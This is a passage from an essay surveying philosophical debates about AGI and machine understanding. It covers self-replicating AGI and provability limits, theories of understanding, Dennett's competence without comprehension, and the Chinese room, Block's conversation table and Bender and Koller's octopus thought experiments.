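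Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explored partial ways around the obstacle. Logicians have also constructed endless descending chains of theories, but Alexander argues that these work only in languages weaker than those an AGI would understand. The obstacle arises because the AI requires proof. Human engineers build aeroplanes and AI systems without proving that their own reasoning is sound, and an AI that relied on testing, as they do, wouldn't face the obstacle in this form.

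### The argument that no algorithm can be an AGI

In *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, Mappouras and Rossides (2025) make a broader argument that would rule out AGI altogether. They define AGI as the ability to innovate in a field in a way that unlocks previously unknown "functional capabilities". They argue that an algorithm can use, combine and rearrange the functional capabilities it already has, but cannot demonstrate new ones. If so, no AI can be truly creative in science, art or any other field.

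The idea behind the definition appears in an earlier paper, *Turing Test 2.0* (Mappouras, 2025). The paper divides the information in a system into functional information, which enables the system to do something, and non-functional information, which the system has but can't use. It defines general intelligence as the ability to turn some non-functional information into functional information without being taught.

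Mappouras gives the example of Alan Turing's work on Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Turing knew how Enigma worked and had intercepted messages, but he couldn't decrypt them quickly enough. He noticed that certain words and phrases, such as those in weather reports, kept recurring. They had been in the messages all along, but noticing them let him break the code faster.

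*Turing Test 2.0* treats this as something a machine might do. A system passes if it starts without the information needed for a task, gets no outside help except being told whether each attempt succeeded, and becomes able to do the task consistently. Passing any one such test is enough for general intelligence.

That standard is easy to meet. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and a way to tell who had won, and it learned strategy by playing against itself, without being taught any. On a natural reading, it turned unusable information into usable information.

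Nils Aall Barricelli had done something similar, on a much smaller scale, by 1960. *From Idea to Reality* describes how he set up patterns of numbers that reproduced inside a computer. When two patterns were due to occupy the same place in memory, they played a simple game called Tac Tix to decide which one got it. Barricelli devised a way to read part of each pattern as a strategy, but he didn't supply good strategies. The proportion of patterns that played with some skill rose in several runs, though not all.

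Mappouras and Rossides could reply that these abilities were already present in the learning algorithm. Whether their theorem is true then depends on what "present" means. If an ability is present whenever the algorithm would eventually develop it, the theorem is true, but only because the definition rules out new abilities. If an ability is present only when the system can use it at the start, the theorem is false, because AlphaGo Zero couldn't play well at the start.

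The same question arises for people. If Turing's brain followed physical laws that a computer could simulate, his insight about Enigma was also "present" beforehand in his brain and the messages he saw. To claim that people create new abilities and algorithms don't, Mappouras and Rossides need a reason to think that brains do something no algorithm can. The history of human invention isn't such a reason, because it shows only that people come to do things they couldn't do before, as learning programs also do.

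Anyone who allows combinations also concedes a great deal, because every program is a combination of elementary instructions and every proof is a combination of logical steps. Turing found a new way to break the code by combining what he knew about the machine with what he noticed in the messages.

*Will AI Succeed?* says that no argument of this type against AI has won general acceptance, unlike the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. That proof depends on an exact definition of "halt", and a similar proof about "new functional capability" would need an exact definition of that term too.

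### Consequences for the creation test

Von Neumann's design removes the objection that the creation test is impossible to pass. If an AGI is a machine made of standard parts, someone could in principle attach a constructor, a copier, a controller and a description of the whole, and it would produce more AGIs. But the same attachments would let a dishwasher produce more dishwashers, so if the test is meant to reveal something about intelligence, it has to require the AGI to come up with the description itself.

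Alexander's theorem implies that no truthful AGI of his idealised kind could pass a stricter version of the test, in which it must be able to create another AGI alone, knowing the new AGI's code and knowing that it is truthful. The second AGI would have to be able to create a third in the same way, and so on, which would give the endless line that the theorem forbids. A defender of the test might favour the stricter version because it seems responsible to demand that an AGI fully understand and vouch for whatever it creates.

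Defenders can drop the requirement that an AGI work alone. This is close to the view of Alexander, who suggests that the ability to collaborate with other AGIs in creating new ones should be a fundamental part of being an AGI. Alternatively, defenders can let an AGI create something without being certain that its creation is truthful. AI companies already work this way, and it would be strange to ask more of a machine than of the people who built it.

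None of these theorems shows that an AGI must be able to design another. A truthful AGI in Alexander's sense need only know things, and the agents in his 2019 paper just list theorems in an empty room. He assumes that some AGIs create others and works out what follows. Whether a particular machine could design another AGI depends on its engineering skill, which its ordinal rank doesn't measure.

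## What understanding adds to a correct answer

There are at least three ways to solve a Rubik's cube. A person can think hard about each move, which is slow and usually fails. She can look for sequences of turns that move a few pieces and leave the rest alone, then combine them. Or, like most people who can solve the cube, she can memorise sequences that others have found and apply each one when she sees the right pattern.

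All three methods can end with the same solved cube, so the result doesn't show which one she used. They differ in what else they let her do. Suppose two sequences, A and B, move only one piece in common. If she does A, then B, then undoes A, then undoes B, only three pieces end up in different places. Someone who has memorised the combined sequence knows only what it does, but someone who knows how it was built can invent new ones.

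Changing a Rubik's Cube can show whether someone understands how to solve it or has only memorised sequences of moves. If each face has a picture on it instead of a plain colour, the centre squares also have to be the right way up. The memorised sequences can leave a centre sideways, and a person who knows only those sequences has no way to fix it. Someone who knows how to find sequences can look for one that turns a centre.

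Or suppose a friend takes the cube apart and puts one edge piece back the wrong way round. Turning the faces can only flip edges in even numbers, so nobody can solve this cube by turning them. The person working from memory may keep repeating her sequences, while the person who understands the cube will stop because she realises it was put together wrongly. A changed puzzle only tests understanding if the person hasn't memorised an answer to it too. This test would fail if the first person had read in a guide that a cube with a single flipped edge can't be solved.

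### True belief and knowledge

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* distinguishes three things people say they understand. "I understand that the meeting is at two" usually means the speaker knows a fact. "I understand why the house burned down" expresses understanding-why. "I understand chemistry" expresses understanding of a whole subject, which philosophers call objectual understanding. Understanding what words mean is a separate topic in the philosophy of language.

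True beliefs about a subject aren't enough for understanding it, since a student can memorise an accurate textbook and understand very little. Knowledge may not be enough either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which someone learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity makes the tides rise and fall. She now knows the cause, but Pritchard expects her to keep asking questions until she sees how the cause produces the effect.

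Some philosophers think a person can also understand without knowing. Suppose your house burns down because of faulty wiring, and every source but one gives a plausible but false account of the fire. By luck, you consult the one that is right. Pritchard and Alison Hills hold that you can then understand why the house burned down, even though your luck prevents you from knowing why. Jonathan Kvanvig goes further and thinks a reader could come to understand history from a bad book if the reader's dyslexia happened to turn all its errors into truths. Others find it implausible that anyone could understand the world through such luck.

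The dispute matters for machines because a language model gets its abilities in an unusual way, by learning to continue text. If how a person came to understand something matters as little as Kvanvig thinks, this history doesn't count against the model. We would have to judge the model by what it can do now, or by what is inside it.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that scientific communities could accumulate more and more impressive knowledge while losing the ability to understand or challenge it. Understanding, on its account, includes being able to explain a claim's assumptions, methods and limitations, and to reject the claim when necessary. People need these abilities to check AI systems, because a check that relies wholly on those systems isn't independent.

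### Hills's six abilities

Hills holds that to understand why something is so, a person must be able to treat the reason as the reason, and not merely believe or know that it is the reason.

Let *p* be "this cube can't be solved" and let *q* be the reason, "one edge is the wrong way round". Let *p′* and *q′* be a similar fact and its reason, such as "that cube can't be solved" and "one corner is twisted". According to the Internet Encyclopedia, Hills requires the ability to:

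1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in one's own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p*, or that *p* is probable;
4. conclude from *q′* that *p′*, or that *p′* is probable;
5. give *q* as the explanation when told that *p*;
6. give *q′* as the explanation when told that *p′*.

Someone who has memorised the rule about flipped edges can manage the third and fifth items, but she will have trouble with the twisted corner unless she knows why the rule holds. Hills allows that people can have these abilities to different degrees, and that some cases may require further ones.

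Emily Sullivan objects in *Understanding: not know-how* that ordinary knowledge requires the same kind of abilities. I know that a traffic light is red only if I would have noticed had it been green, so even this simple knowledge involves responding correctly to changed conditions. A defender of Hills could reply that I could already see before I looked at the light, whereas someone who comes to understand the cube gains a new ability.

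Understanding-why also differs from being good at a task. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions chicken-sexers, who can tell male chicks from female ones but may be unable to say how. Their skill is valuable, but they would fail Hills's second condition if asked why a particular chick is male.

### Theories and whole subjects

According to the philosopher of science Henk de Regt, we understand a phenomenon scientifically if and only if we have an explanation of it that is based on an intelligible theory, is internally consistent, and fits the observations. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without "performing exact calculations". This condition for intelligibility is sufficient but not necessary.

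For example, a physicist who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see at once that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often. A student who can only put numbers into a formula may get the exact pressure right without seeing this.

Kvanvig holds that understanding any subject means grasping the "explanatory and conceptual connections between various pieces of information" in it. He allows false beliefs about minor points but requires the central beliefs to be true.

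Catherine Elgin thinks this is too strict. In *An Anatomy of Understanding* (2023), she argues that understanding a subject can't consist only of true beliefs, because science provides understanding through models, idealisations and distortions. Copernicus's central claim that the Earth goes round the sun in a circle was false, yet his theory was a major advance in understanding over Ptolemy's. Pritchard replies that scientists can use an idealisation without believing it. This reply works well for a modern physicist using the ideal gas law, but less well for Copernicus, who believed that the Earth's orbit was circular.

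If Elgin is right, a machine could have some false central beliefs and still understand a subject to some degree. *Explicating objectual understanding* (2019), by Christoph Baumberger, includes degrees in its definition of understanding. On this definition, a person understands a subject through a theory only if she is sufficiently committed to the theory. How well she understands the subject depends on how well she can use the theory, how well the theory fits the facts and how well justified her commitment is.

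Many of these accounts rely on the word "grasp", and the Internet Encyclopedia criticizes philosophers for often leaving it as a metaphor. People who disagree about whether machines understand tend to disagree about what grasping something requires. It could require certain abilities, the right internal model, or something that neither provides.

### Understanding as a range of abilities

In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron et al., 2024), De Regt and three colleagues propose testing people and machines in the same way. They point out that teachers judge whether students understand by setting exams and exercises, not by inspecting their brains. They see no reason why understanding couldn't also come about through a mechanism unlike ours.

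Their framework measures how far someone, or something, understands a phenomenon by three kinds of question:

| Question | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Access to enough relevant information | What is the charge of the electron? |
| Why? | Giving consistent explanations that fit the evidence | Why do both hedgehogs and bears hibernate? |
| What if? | Working out how things would differ in other circumstances | What would happen to the period of this weight on a spring if the spring were stiffer? |

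What-if questions are the most demanding because they require a good explanation and knowledge of when it applies. Barman and colleagues still want to ask the easier questions, because otherwise they would have to conclude that anyone who can't reason about changed circumstances has no understanding at all.

They call on scientists in each field to write such tests and combine them into a public benchmark. They propose this benchmark but report no scores for any machine. They admit that it would be hard to agree on how high a score is enough, and that a model's answers can depend on a question's wording. They also want testers to keep the answers off the internet and ask why-questions in unusual forms, so that memory alone won't be enough to pass.

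In an earlier paper, *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn, Pollice and colleagues suggest that a machine has gained scientific understanding if it can pass that understanding on to a human expert. In their test, a machine would teach a student a theory, and a referee would question both of them separately. The machine would pass if the referee couldn't tell whose explanations were better. Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher could fail because of a bad student, and that a teacher and student who were equally wrong could pass. They would test the student before and after the lessons, and test the teacher separately.

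On any account of this kind, a machine understands if it can solve enough tasks of the right kinds. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) gives the most permissive version, a functional definition that researchers would apply one benchmark at a time. By this definition, a chess program functionally understands chess, and a chatbot that succeeded on every possible benchmark would have complete functional understanding.

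This version depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. If the benchmark for multiplication contains only products of numbers up to 999, the program that looks up its answers in a table functionally understands multiplication. But it would fail Barman and colleagues' questions, because it can't answer why 12 times 7 is 84, or how much the product would grow if the 7 were an 8.

Michael Stuart accepts that understanding can be practical but thinks that abilities alone are not enough. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science* (2025), he notes that someone with excellent eyesight can see more than other people without understanding more. A doctor who has learned to find tumours in X-rays does understand something. She has a skill, which in Stuart's sense is learned, specific to a task, and to some extent under her control. For a skill to count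 as understanding in science, the person who has it must also be responsible for it, and developing it must be praiseworthy.

Stuart concludes that no current or near-future algorithm can have this kind of understanding, although scientists can use AI to increase their own. A trained model's abilities are learned, so his conclusion depends mostly on control, responsibility and praise, which seem to concern whether the learner deserves credit. If two doctors could read X-rays and explain their readings equally well, but one had worked hard for the skill and the other had woken up with it, it would be odd to trust only one of them with a difficult scan.

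### Understanding as having the right internal model

Another account of understanding concerns how a system gets its answers. A world model is an internal representation that the system uses to produce its answers, with parts that correspond to parts of the situation. Someone with a mental map of a city can find a way round a closed road by following the streets on the map, while someone who has memorised a list of routes can't.

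The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defines understanding roughly as having a representation that one can modify to draw useful conclusions. The philosopher Stephen Grimm compares what we grasp to a map of which things depend on which. A mind that has grasped the map properly can change one thing on it and work out what else would change.

Keyon Vafa, a Harvard researcher, looks for a stable world model that lets an AI system reason in unfamiliar conditions. The Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* describes a model that he and his colleagues trained on directions in Manhattan. It gave correct routes 99% of the time, but the map implied by its answers included roads that don't exist. Vafa concluded that the model had no real conception of Manhattan. He also finds it hard to imagine any notion of AGI that doesn't involve a good world model.

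On this account, a machine can understand, but correct answers are only evidence that it does. Two systems could give the same answers to every question anyone has asked them, one using a model and the other a huge collection of separate rules. Correct answers to what-if questions are good evidence because answering many new ones without a model is hard. This account and the ability account have the same implications for most systems, but different implications for any system that could pass every test without a model.

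Christoph Kelp objects that someone who knew everything would presumably understand everything, even if she never manipulated a representation. Wilkenfeld's supporters can deny that knowing every fact is enough for understanding, as they already do in the case of the student with the textbook.

It is also unclear how accurate the model must be. A map of an underground railway distorts nearly every distance but is still excellent for choosing trains. People's models are often poor too. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people tend to think they understand how a helicopter gets off the ground, or how pedalling moves a bicycle forward, when they are badly wrong. A standard that rules out every machine with a faulty model would therefore rule out most people as well.

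### Understanding as meaning, experience or consciousness

Some people think neither abilities nor models are enough for understanding. Cheryl Chen, a philosopher at Harvard, told the Gazette that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not". When a person says it's raining, we assume she has felt rain and may have regretted not bringing an umbrella.

Others say that meaning is missing. On this view, a computer manipulates symbols according to rules about their shapes, and those rules don't specify what the symbols are about. John Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument for this, and *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* describes it as an attempt to show that purely formal processes are insufficient for genuine understanding. Still others say that understanding requires consciousness, meaning that there must be something it is like to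 understand.

If any of these requirements is right, no amount of correct solving is enough for understanding. But a robot with cameras and hands might meet some of them. It could have a sort of life in the world, and its symbols might get their meaning from what it saw and touched. Someone who requires consciousness would still want to know whether the robot felt anything.

These requirements are most convincing for words about experience. A machine that has never felt anything plausibly doesn't fully understand "tickle". They are less convincing for understanding-why. To understand why a cube with one flipped edge can't be solved, a person needs to recognize that each turn flips an even number of edges, and it's hard to see how having felt rain would help. So a machine might lack a full understanding of some words and still understand why a theorem is true.

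De Regt separates understanding from the feeling of understanding, which he considers neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A conspiracy theorist, for example, may feel strongly that everything makes sense without understanding it. If the feeling isn't necessary, a machine's lack of an "aha" experience wouldn't show that it had failed to understand. Understanding could still require consciousness, because being conscious is more than having that one feeling.

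*Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* asks on what basis we can keep denying that deep learning systems understand, once they form hidden representations and can learn almost any task. A defender of Searle can reply that the denial never depended on machines lacking these abilities, but on that view nothing a machine does could count as evidence that it understands.

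### Competence without comprehension

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people have the relation between ability and understanding backwards. In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009), he compares Charles Darwin, who showed that a process with no understanding could produce well-designed organisms, with Alan Turing, who showed that a perfect computing machine doesn't need to know what arithmetic is.

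Before Turing, "computers" were people who calculated for a living and had to understand some mathematics. In a passage that Durusau quotes, Dennett says Turing realised that one could "squeeze out the last tiny smidgens of understanding" from these tasks until only mechanical steps were left. Dennett calls the result competence without comprehension. In an essay excerpted as *competence without comprehension* (2012), he suggests that we resist the idea partly because we send children to school to comprehend things so that they will become competent. He accepts that this is almost always the right approach for people.

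The multiplication table is a clear case of competence without comprehension, but Dennett didn't conclude that comprehension is an illusion or that machines can never have it. He told Big Think that comprehension is an effect of many competences, not an independent source of them. He also thought it comes in degrees. A child who can only recite "12 times 7 is 84" comprehends very little. She comprehends more if she can also lay out 12 rows of 7 coins, notice that 7 rows of 12 give the same number, and see that 85 must be wrong because 12 times any whole number is even. On Dennett's view, comprehension is not a separate ability that appears later and takes over from these.

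Critics reply that Dennett changes the subject. They asked whether anything is present besides competence, and he describes more competence and calls it comprehension. They argue that if a machine can do one thing without understanding it, giving it a thousand such abilities does not give it understanding.

That last step doesn't follow, because a whole can have properties that none of its parts has. No single neuron understands multiplication either, but people do. Critics need to say what people have that a large enough set of competences would lack. In an earlier essay, *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, Dennett complained that Searle credited the brain with important causal powers but never specified them.

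Dennett's account explains what comprehension does. If his critics mean the word to include consciousness, though, they are right that a list of competences leaves open whether a machine comprehends. For the narrower question of whether a machine grasps why a result is correct, his view seems more useful, since it specifies what to look for.

### The debate about language models

A 2022 survey asked natural language processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 who answered, 51% said yes and 49% said no (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*). Each researcher had to decide what counts as non-trivial, so two of them could have agreed about everything a model can do and still given opposite answers.

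People who thought models understand cited their fluent conversation and high scores. Their opponents replied that people readily see understanding in anything that talks, as users of the simple chatbot ELIZA did in the 1960s, and that high scores can come from shortcuts. BERT, a 2018 model, did almost as well as people at choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

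Mitchell and Krakauer think human understanding rests on concepts, which they describe as mental models that include knowledge of causes. People can build such models from little data and use them to predict, explain and imagine alternatives. In 2023 they judged that AI systems lacked these abilities, apart from limited signs of them in the largest models. Those systems were much weaker than the ones of 2026, so this judgement doesn't settle what current systems can do.

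Mitchell and Krakauer separate three disputes. The first is whether it is a mistake to speak of understanding in a system that connects words only with other words. The second is whether such systems form concepts like ours without any physical experience. The third is whether a vast enough set of statistical associations could do everything human understanding does, even without such concepts. They also ask whether, if it could, we should still call the associations shortcuts or recognise a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

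Researchers can look inside a model to investigate its concepts and give it new problems to test its abilities. Neither method can show whether a system that did well on both would still lack meaning, so philosophers have turned to thought experiments.

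## Thought experiments about answering without understanding

Several thought experiments describe something that answers well but, according to their inventors, lacks understanding or intelligence. The best known involve a man in a locked room, a machine with a table of conversations, and an octopus that listens to an undersea cable. They are often cited together, but they support different conclusions.

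### The Chinese room

Searle (1980) wrote *Minds, Brains, and Programs* in response to claims about a program, built by Roger Schank's group at Yale, that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A person can work out that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though this isn't in the story, and Schank's program could answer questions of this kind too. Searle uses "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands such stories. He has no objection to "weak AI", which treats the computer only as a tool for studying the mind.

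John Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. Following the rules, he identifies incoming symbols purely by their shapes and sends out other symbols in response. If the rules are good enough, people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he doesn't know that the symbols are about hamburgers or that he is answering questions.

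We can set out his argument like this:

1. A person who knows no Chinese could run any program by hand, even one that answers questions in Chinese perfectly.
2. Running the program wouldn't make him understand Chinese.
3. If he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does.
4. A computer running a program has nothing relevant that the room lacks.
5. So a computer doesn't understand Chinese just because it runs a program.

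One objection to the first premise is that no person could do the work. A language model with 100 billion weights does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce each word or part of a word. At one operation per second, that would take a person more than 6,000 years. Searle can reply that the task only needs to be possible in principle, which seems right, but our intuition about what a man shuffling cards would understand may be unreliable for a process on this scale.

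Critics of the second premise object that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agrees, and says he understands French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he understands no Chinese at all, and he thinks this clear case is enough for his argument.

The systems reply targets the third premise. On this view, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. If someone objects that the man's head now contains two subsystems, one for each language, Searle replies that they are nothing alike. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.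 He adds that if using a program to turn inputs into outputs were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

Searle's answer about memorising relies on a doubtful step. He concludes that no part of the man understands Chinese because the man himself doesn't. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks, just as a resident of a town can be a member of parliament although the town is not.

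The step also fails for abilities. Suppose the man has memorised rules for playing chess in a notation he doesn't recognise. He could beat a grandmaster without knowing he was playing a game, but he couldn't suggest a good move if we showed him a chessboard. The set of rules he follows would still be good at chess. Searle could accept this about chess and deny it about understanding, but he would need a further reason.

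### Robots and simulated brains

Two other replies attack the fourth premise by giving the computer something the room lacks. In the robot reply, the computer controls a body with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can see and act. Searle first points out that this concedes his main point, because it adds a causal connection with the world to symbol manipulation. Then he puts himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

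In the brain simulator reply, the program copies the sequence of nerve-cell firings in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. If we deny that the machine understands the story, it seems we must also deny that the speaker does. Searle replaces the man's cards with a huge set of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a connection between nerve cells. The man looks up which valves to turn, and Chinese answers come out. According to Searle, neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and the two together don't either. He argues that the simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding.

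Someone might combine all these replies and imagine a robot with a simulated brain that behaves exactly like a person. Searle admits that we would find it irresistible to think such a robot had a mind if we knew nothing more about it. But he thinks we would see it as an ingenious dummy if we learned that a man inside was following rules about shapes.

He deals the same way with the objection that we know only from their behaviour that other people understand. He says the problem is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we find out that they do.

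### The premise about formal rules

Searle can give the same kind of answer to each reply because he relies on a more general premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* refers to a later version of his case as a "derivation from axioms". In outline, it runs:

1. Programs are formal, which means that their rules deal with symbols only by shape.
2. Minds have contents, so that a thought is about something.
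3. Following formal rules is never enough to give symbols a meaning.
4. So running a program is never enough for having a mind.

One objection to the first premise is that a running computer is a physical object, with electric currents as well as rules. Searle agrees that it is physical, but replies that the same program could run on water pipes, so the currents can't be part of what the program contributes.

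The second premise is hard to deny, though the computer scientist John McCarthy weakened it by allowing that even thermostats have beliefs. If a thermostat's state can be about the temperature, then even very simple systems can have mental contents, and programs might have them too. Searle thinks that a theory with this result is false, because the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't.

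Most of the dispute is about the third premise. The room supports it only for someone who has already rejected the systems reply. Searle also argues that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet, so there is no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

But some simulations produce the real thing. If a computer simulates a clerk multiplying 12 by 7, it gets 84, which is the actual product. So the question is whether understanding is more like rain or multiplication. Someone who thinks understanding consists of abilities will say it is more like multiplication. Searle would answer that the computer has no idea that "84" means 84. That is true if his third premise is true, but it doesn't show that the premise is true.

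Searle accepts that machines can think, because he considers brains to be machines. He holds that an artificial nervous system enough like ours would think too, and that it might even work with a different chemistry, as he supposes a Martian's brain could. When critics say that engineers may one day build devices with whatever causes understanding, he has no objection, but he notes that this is no longer the claim that programs are enough for understanding.

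He also concedes that a system could have human capacities in some area without "intentionality", the philosophical term for being about something. His example is his desk adding machine, which can calculate. So he thinks a machine can solve tasks without understanding them, and no improvement in a machine's performance could be evidence against his view.

### The table of conversations

Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, asks whether a system's behaviour could be enough to make it intelligent, by which he means having thought or reason. He considers defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This definition improves on Turing's test because it doesn't depend on how gullible the judge is.

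Block's counterexample is a machine with a list of every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one person's remarks all make sense. A large team of programmers writes the list, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types the second sentence. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

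The argument has three premises:

1. There could be a machine with a sensible reply stored for every conversation that fits into an hour.
2. This machine would have the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone said.
3. The machine wouldn't be intelligent.
4. So the capacity to respond sensibly isn't enough for intelligence.

The obvious objection to the first premise is that the list would be too large to store. With 100 symbols to choose from, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible texts of 1,000 characters. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if each atom could store a whole text, we would need 10¹⁹²⁰ universes.

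Most of those texts are gibberish, so Block makes a separate estimate. He uses a figure of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences, supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and assumes that an hour of conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ hour-long conversations.

He also describes a smaller design, a tree with only one reply to each remark. By his figures, the tree needs 10¹⁵ replies for the first exchange, 10³⁰ for the second and 10⁷⁵ for the fifth. The sixth would need 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe, so a tree that used one atom per reply could cover only five exchanges.

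Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents are offering an account of what intelligence is, and a coherent counterexample refutes such an account even if nobody could build it. In the same way, we could reject a definition of "triangle" that included a four-sided figure too large to fit in the universe. He adds that physics may not rule the machine out, because matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, so the tapes could fit inside a head.

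Critics of the second premise say that the machine works only for conversations up to a fixed length. Block answers that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. Critics also object that the machine could not discuss recent news, and Block replies that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe couldn't either.

Block rejects the objection to the third premise that if the table machine's intelligence is really its programmers', the same must hold for any machine that people design. He argues that a machine that learned and solved problems by general methods would have its own intelligence, just as we have ours even though our parents helped to produce it. But when the table machine makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of.

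Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent" by bringing in what happens inside. To show that the ordinary meaning already includes this, he describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man seems like a genius until we learn his method. In *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind*, Cohn-Gordon contrasts an ordinary echo with the nymph Echo in Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, who can only repeat other people's words but uses them to express her own feelings. An ordinary echo could make the same sounds without understanding them.

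### What the table shows about real machines

Block's argument succeeds against the definition. Sensible behaviour doesn't logically entail intelligence, because we can describe without contradiction a system that behaves sensibly but isn't intelligent. To infer intelligence from behaviour, we must also assume something about how the system produces that behaviour.

According to Block, Daniel Dennett suggested that a system would count as intelligent if it responded sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Block replies that this gives up the view that only behaviour matters, because it sets a condition on the internal process. He also thinks it would count other doubtful cases as intelligent, such as a computer that predicts your answers by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Block is right that Dennett's condition isn't purely about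 behaviour, but it is a good rule for the world we live in, where no table of stored conversations could cover more than a few exchanges.

For the same reason, the table tells us little about machines that exist. A language model with a trillion 16-bit weights would have, on Block's figures, about one bit for every 60 possible opening remarks, without counting any later remarks. The model can't store a separate reply to each, so it has to compress, which means using procedures that each cover many cases. The school method of multiplication, for example, fits in a few lines and can produce any entry in a multiplication table.

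Millière and Buckner (2026) accept in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models memorise some passages word for word. But they point out that the models also produce text that isn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount, so the models aren't literally lookup tables.

The arithmetic rules out a pure table but not a large collection of shortcuts, because a system can compress without understanding much. More careful sceptics think models mostly fill in the gaps between memorised examples and do badly on tasks unlike any of them. Millière and Buckner note that some models that solve advanced mathematics problems have still failed at variations on the trick question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Block himself suggests that a few small trees and a bag of conversational tricks might do as well as an ordinary person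 who was bored with the test.

A person can accept this argument without accepting the Chinese room. Block objects to the table because its processing is so simple. He imagines Martians whose minds work very differently from ours and says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He also thinks that some systems in which little people manipulate symbols by rules would be intelligent, if the systems' internal states affect one another as ours do. Searle would say that none of these systems understood anything just by following the rules.

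### The octopus

The octopus thought experiment comes from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020). Two English speakers live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting which signals will follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place.

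The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can send back vague praise. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to defend herself with a few sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are. Bender and Koller therefore predict that a system with only this kind of learning will manage when a familiar reply is good enough but fail when it has to reason about a new situation.

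They argue as follows:

1. The octopus learns only from form, in this case the signals themselves.
2. Meaning connects form with something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to get across.
3. Form alone doesn't contain what a learner needs to work out this connection.
4. So the octopus can't learn meaning, and nor can a language model that learns only from text.

Some philosophers deny that a language model is cut off from the world in the way the first premise suggests. They draw on Saul Kripke's theory that a name refers to a person through a chain of use leading back to that person, even if the speaker knows almost nothing about them. Millière and Buckner report that Mandelkern and Linzen extend this theory to models, which get their words from people already in such chains. Bender and Koller could reply that a speaker who borrows a name at least intends to refer to the same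 person as others, and it isn't clear that a model has intentions.

Piantadosi and Hill challenge the second premise. They think a word gets its meaning from its connections with other words and ideas, and mention "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which have no clear object in the world. Their view is more plausible for "justice" than for "stick". Millière and Buckner add that a model's statistics might only imitate the connections that matter.

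People often object to the third premise by saying that the internet must contain enough text. Bender and Koller answer that the amount is irrelevant, because the octopus can listen for as long as it likes. This reply works if form contains no information about the outside world. But the islanders write about storms when there are storms, so a listener could learn a lot about how such events are related without learning what they look like.

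### What has happened to the octopus's prediction

When Bender and Koller gave the request about the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, its replies were of little use. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard, Portelance and colleagues found that the best models still lapsed into incoherence, but warned that scepticism about future models "may be premature".

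Models have improved greatly since then. Millière and Buckner report that the leading ones match or exceed human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, and reliably pass short Turing tests. Today's leading chatbots can all suggest how to use sticks to fend off a bear. The prediction was wrong as a forecast of what systems that learn mainly from text would be able to do.

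There are two good replies to Bender and Koller's argument. The octopus heard only two people chatting, while language models are trained on thousands of accounts of bears, so the islander's request isn't new to them in the same way. Developers also now train models further using people's rankings of their answers, so the models no longer learn from form alone.

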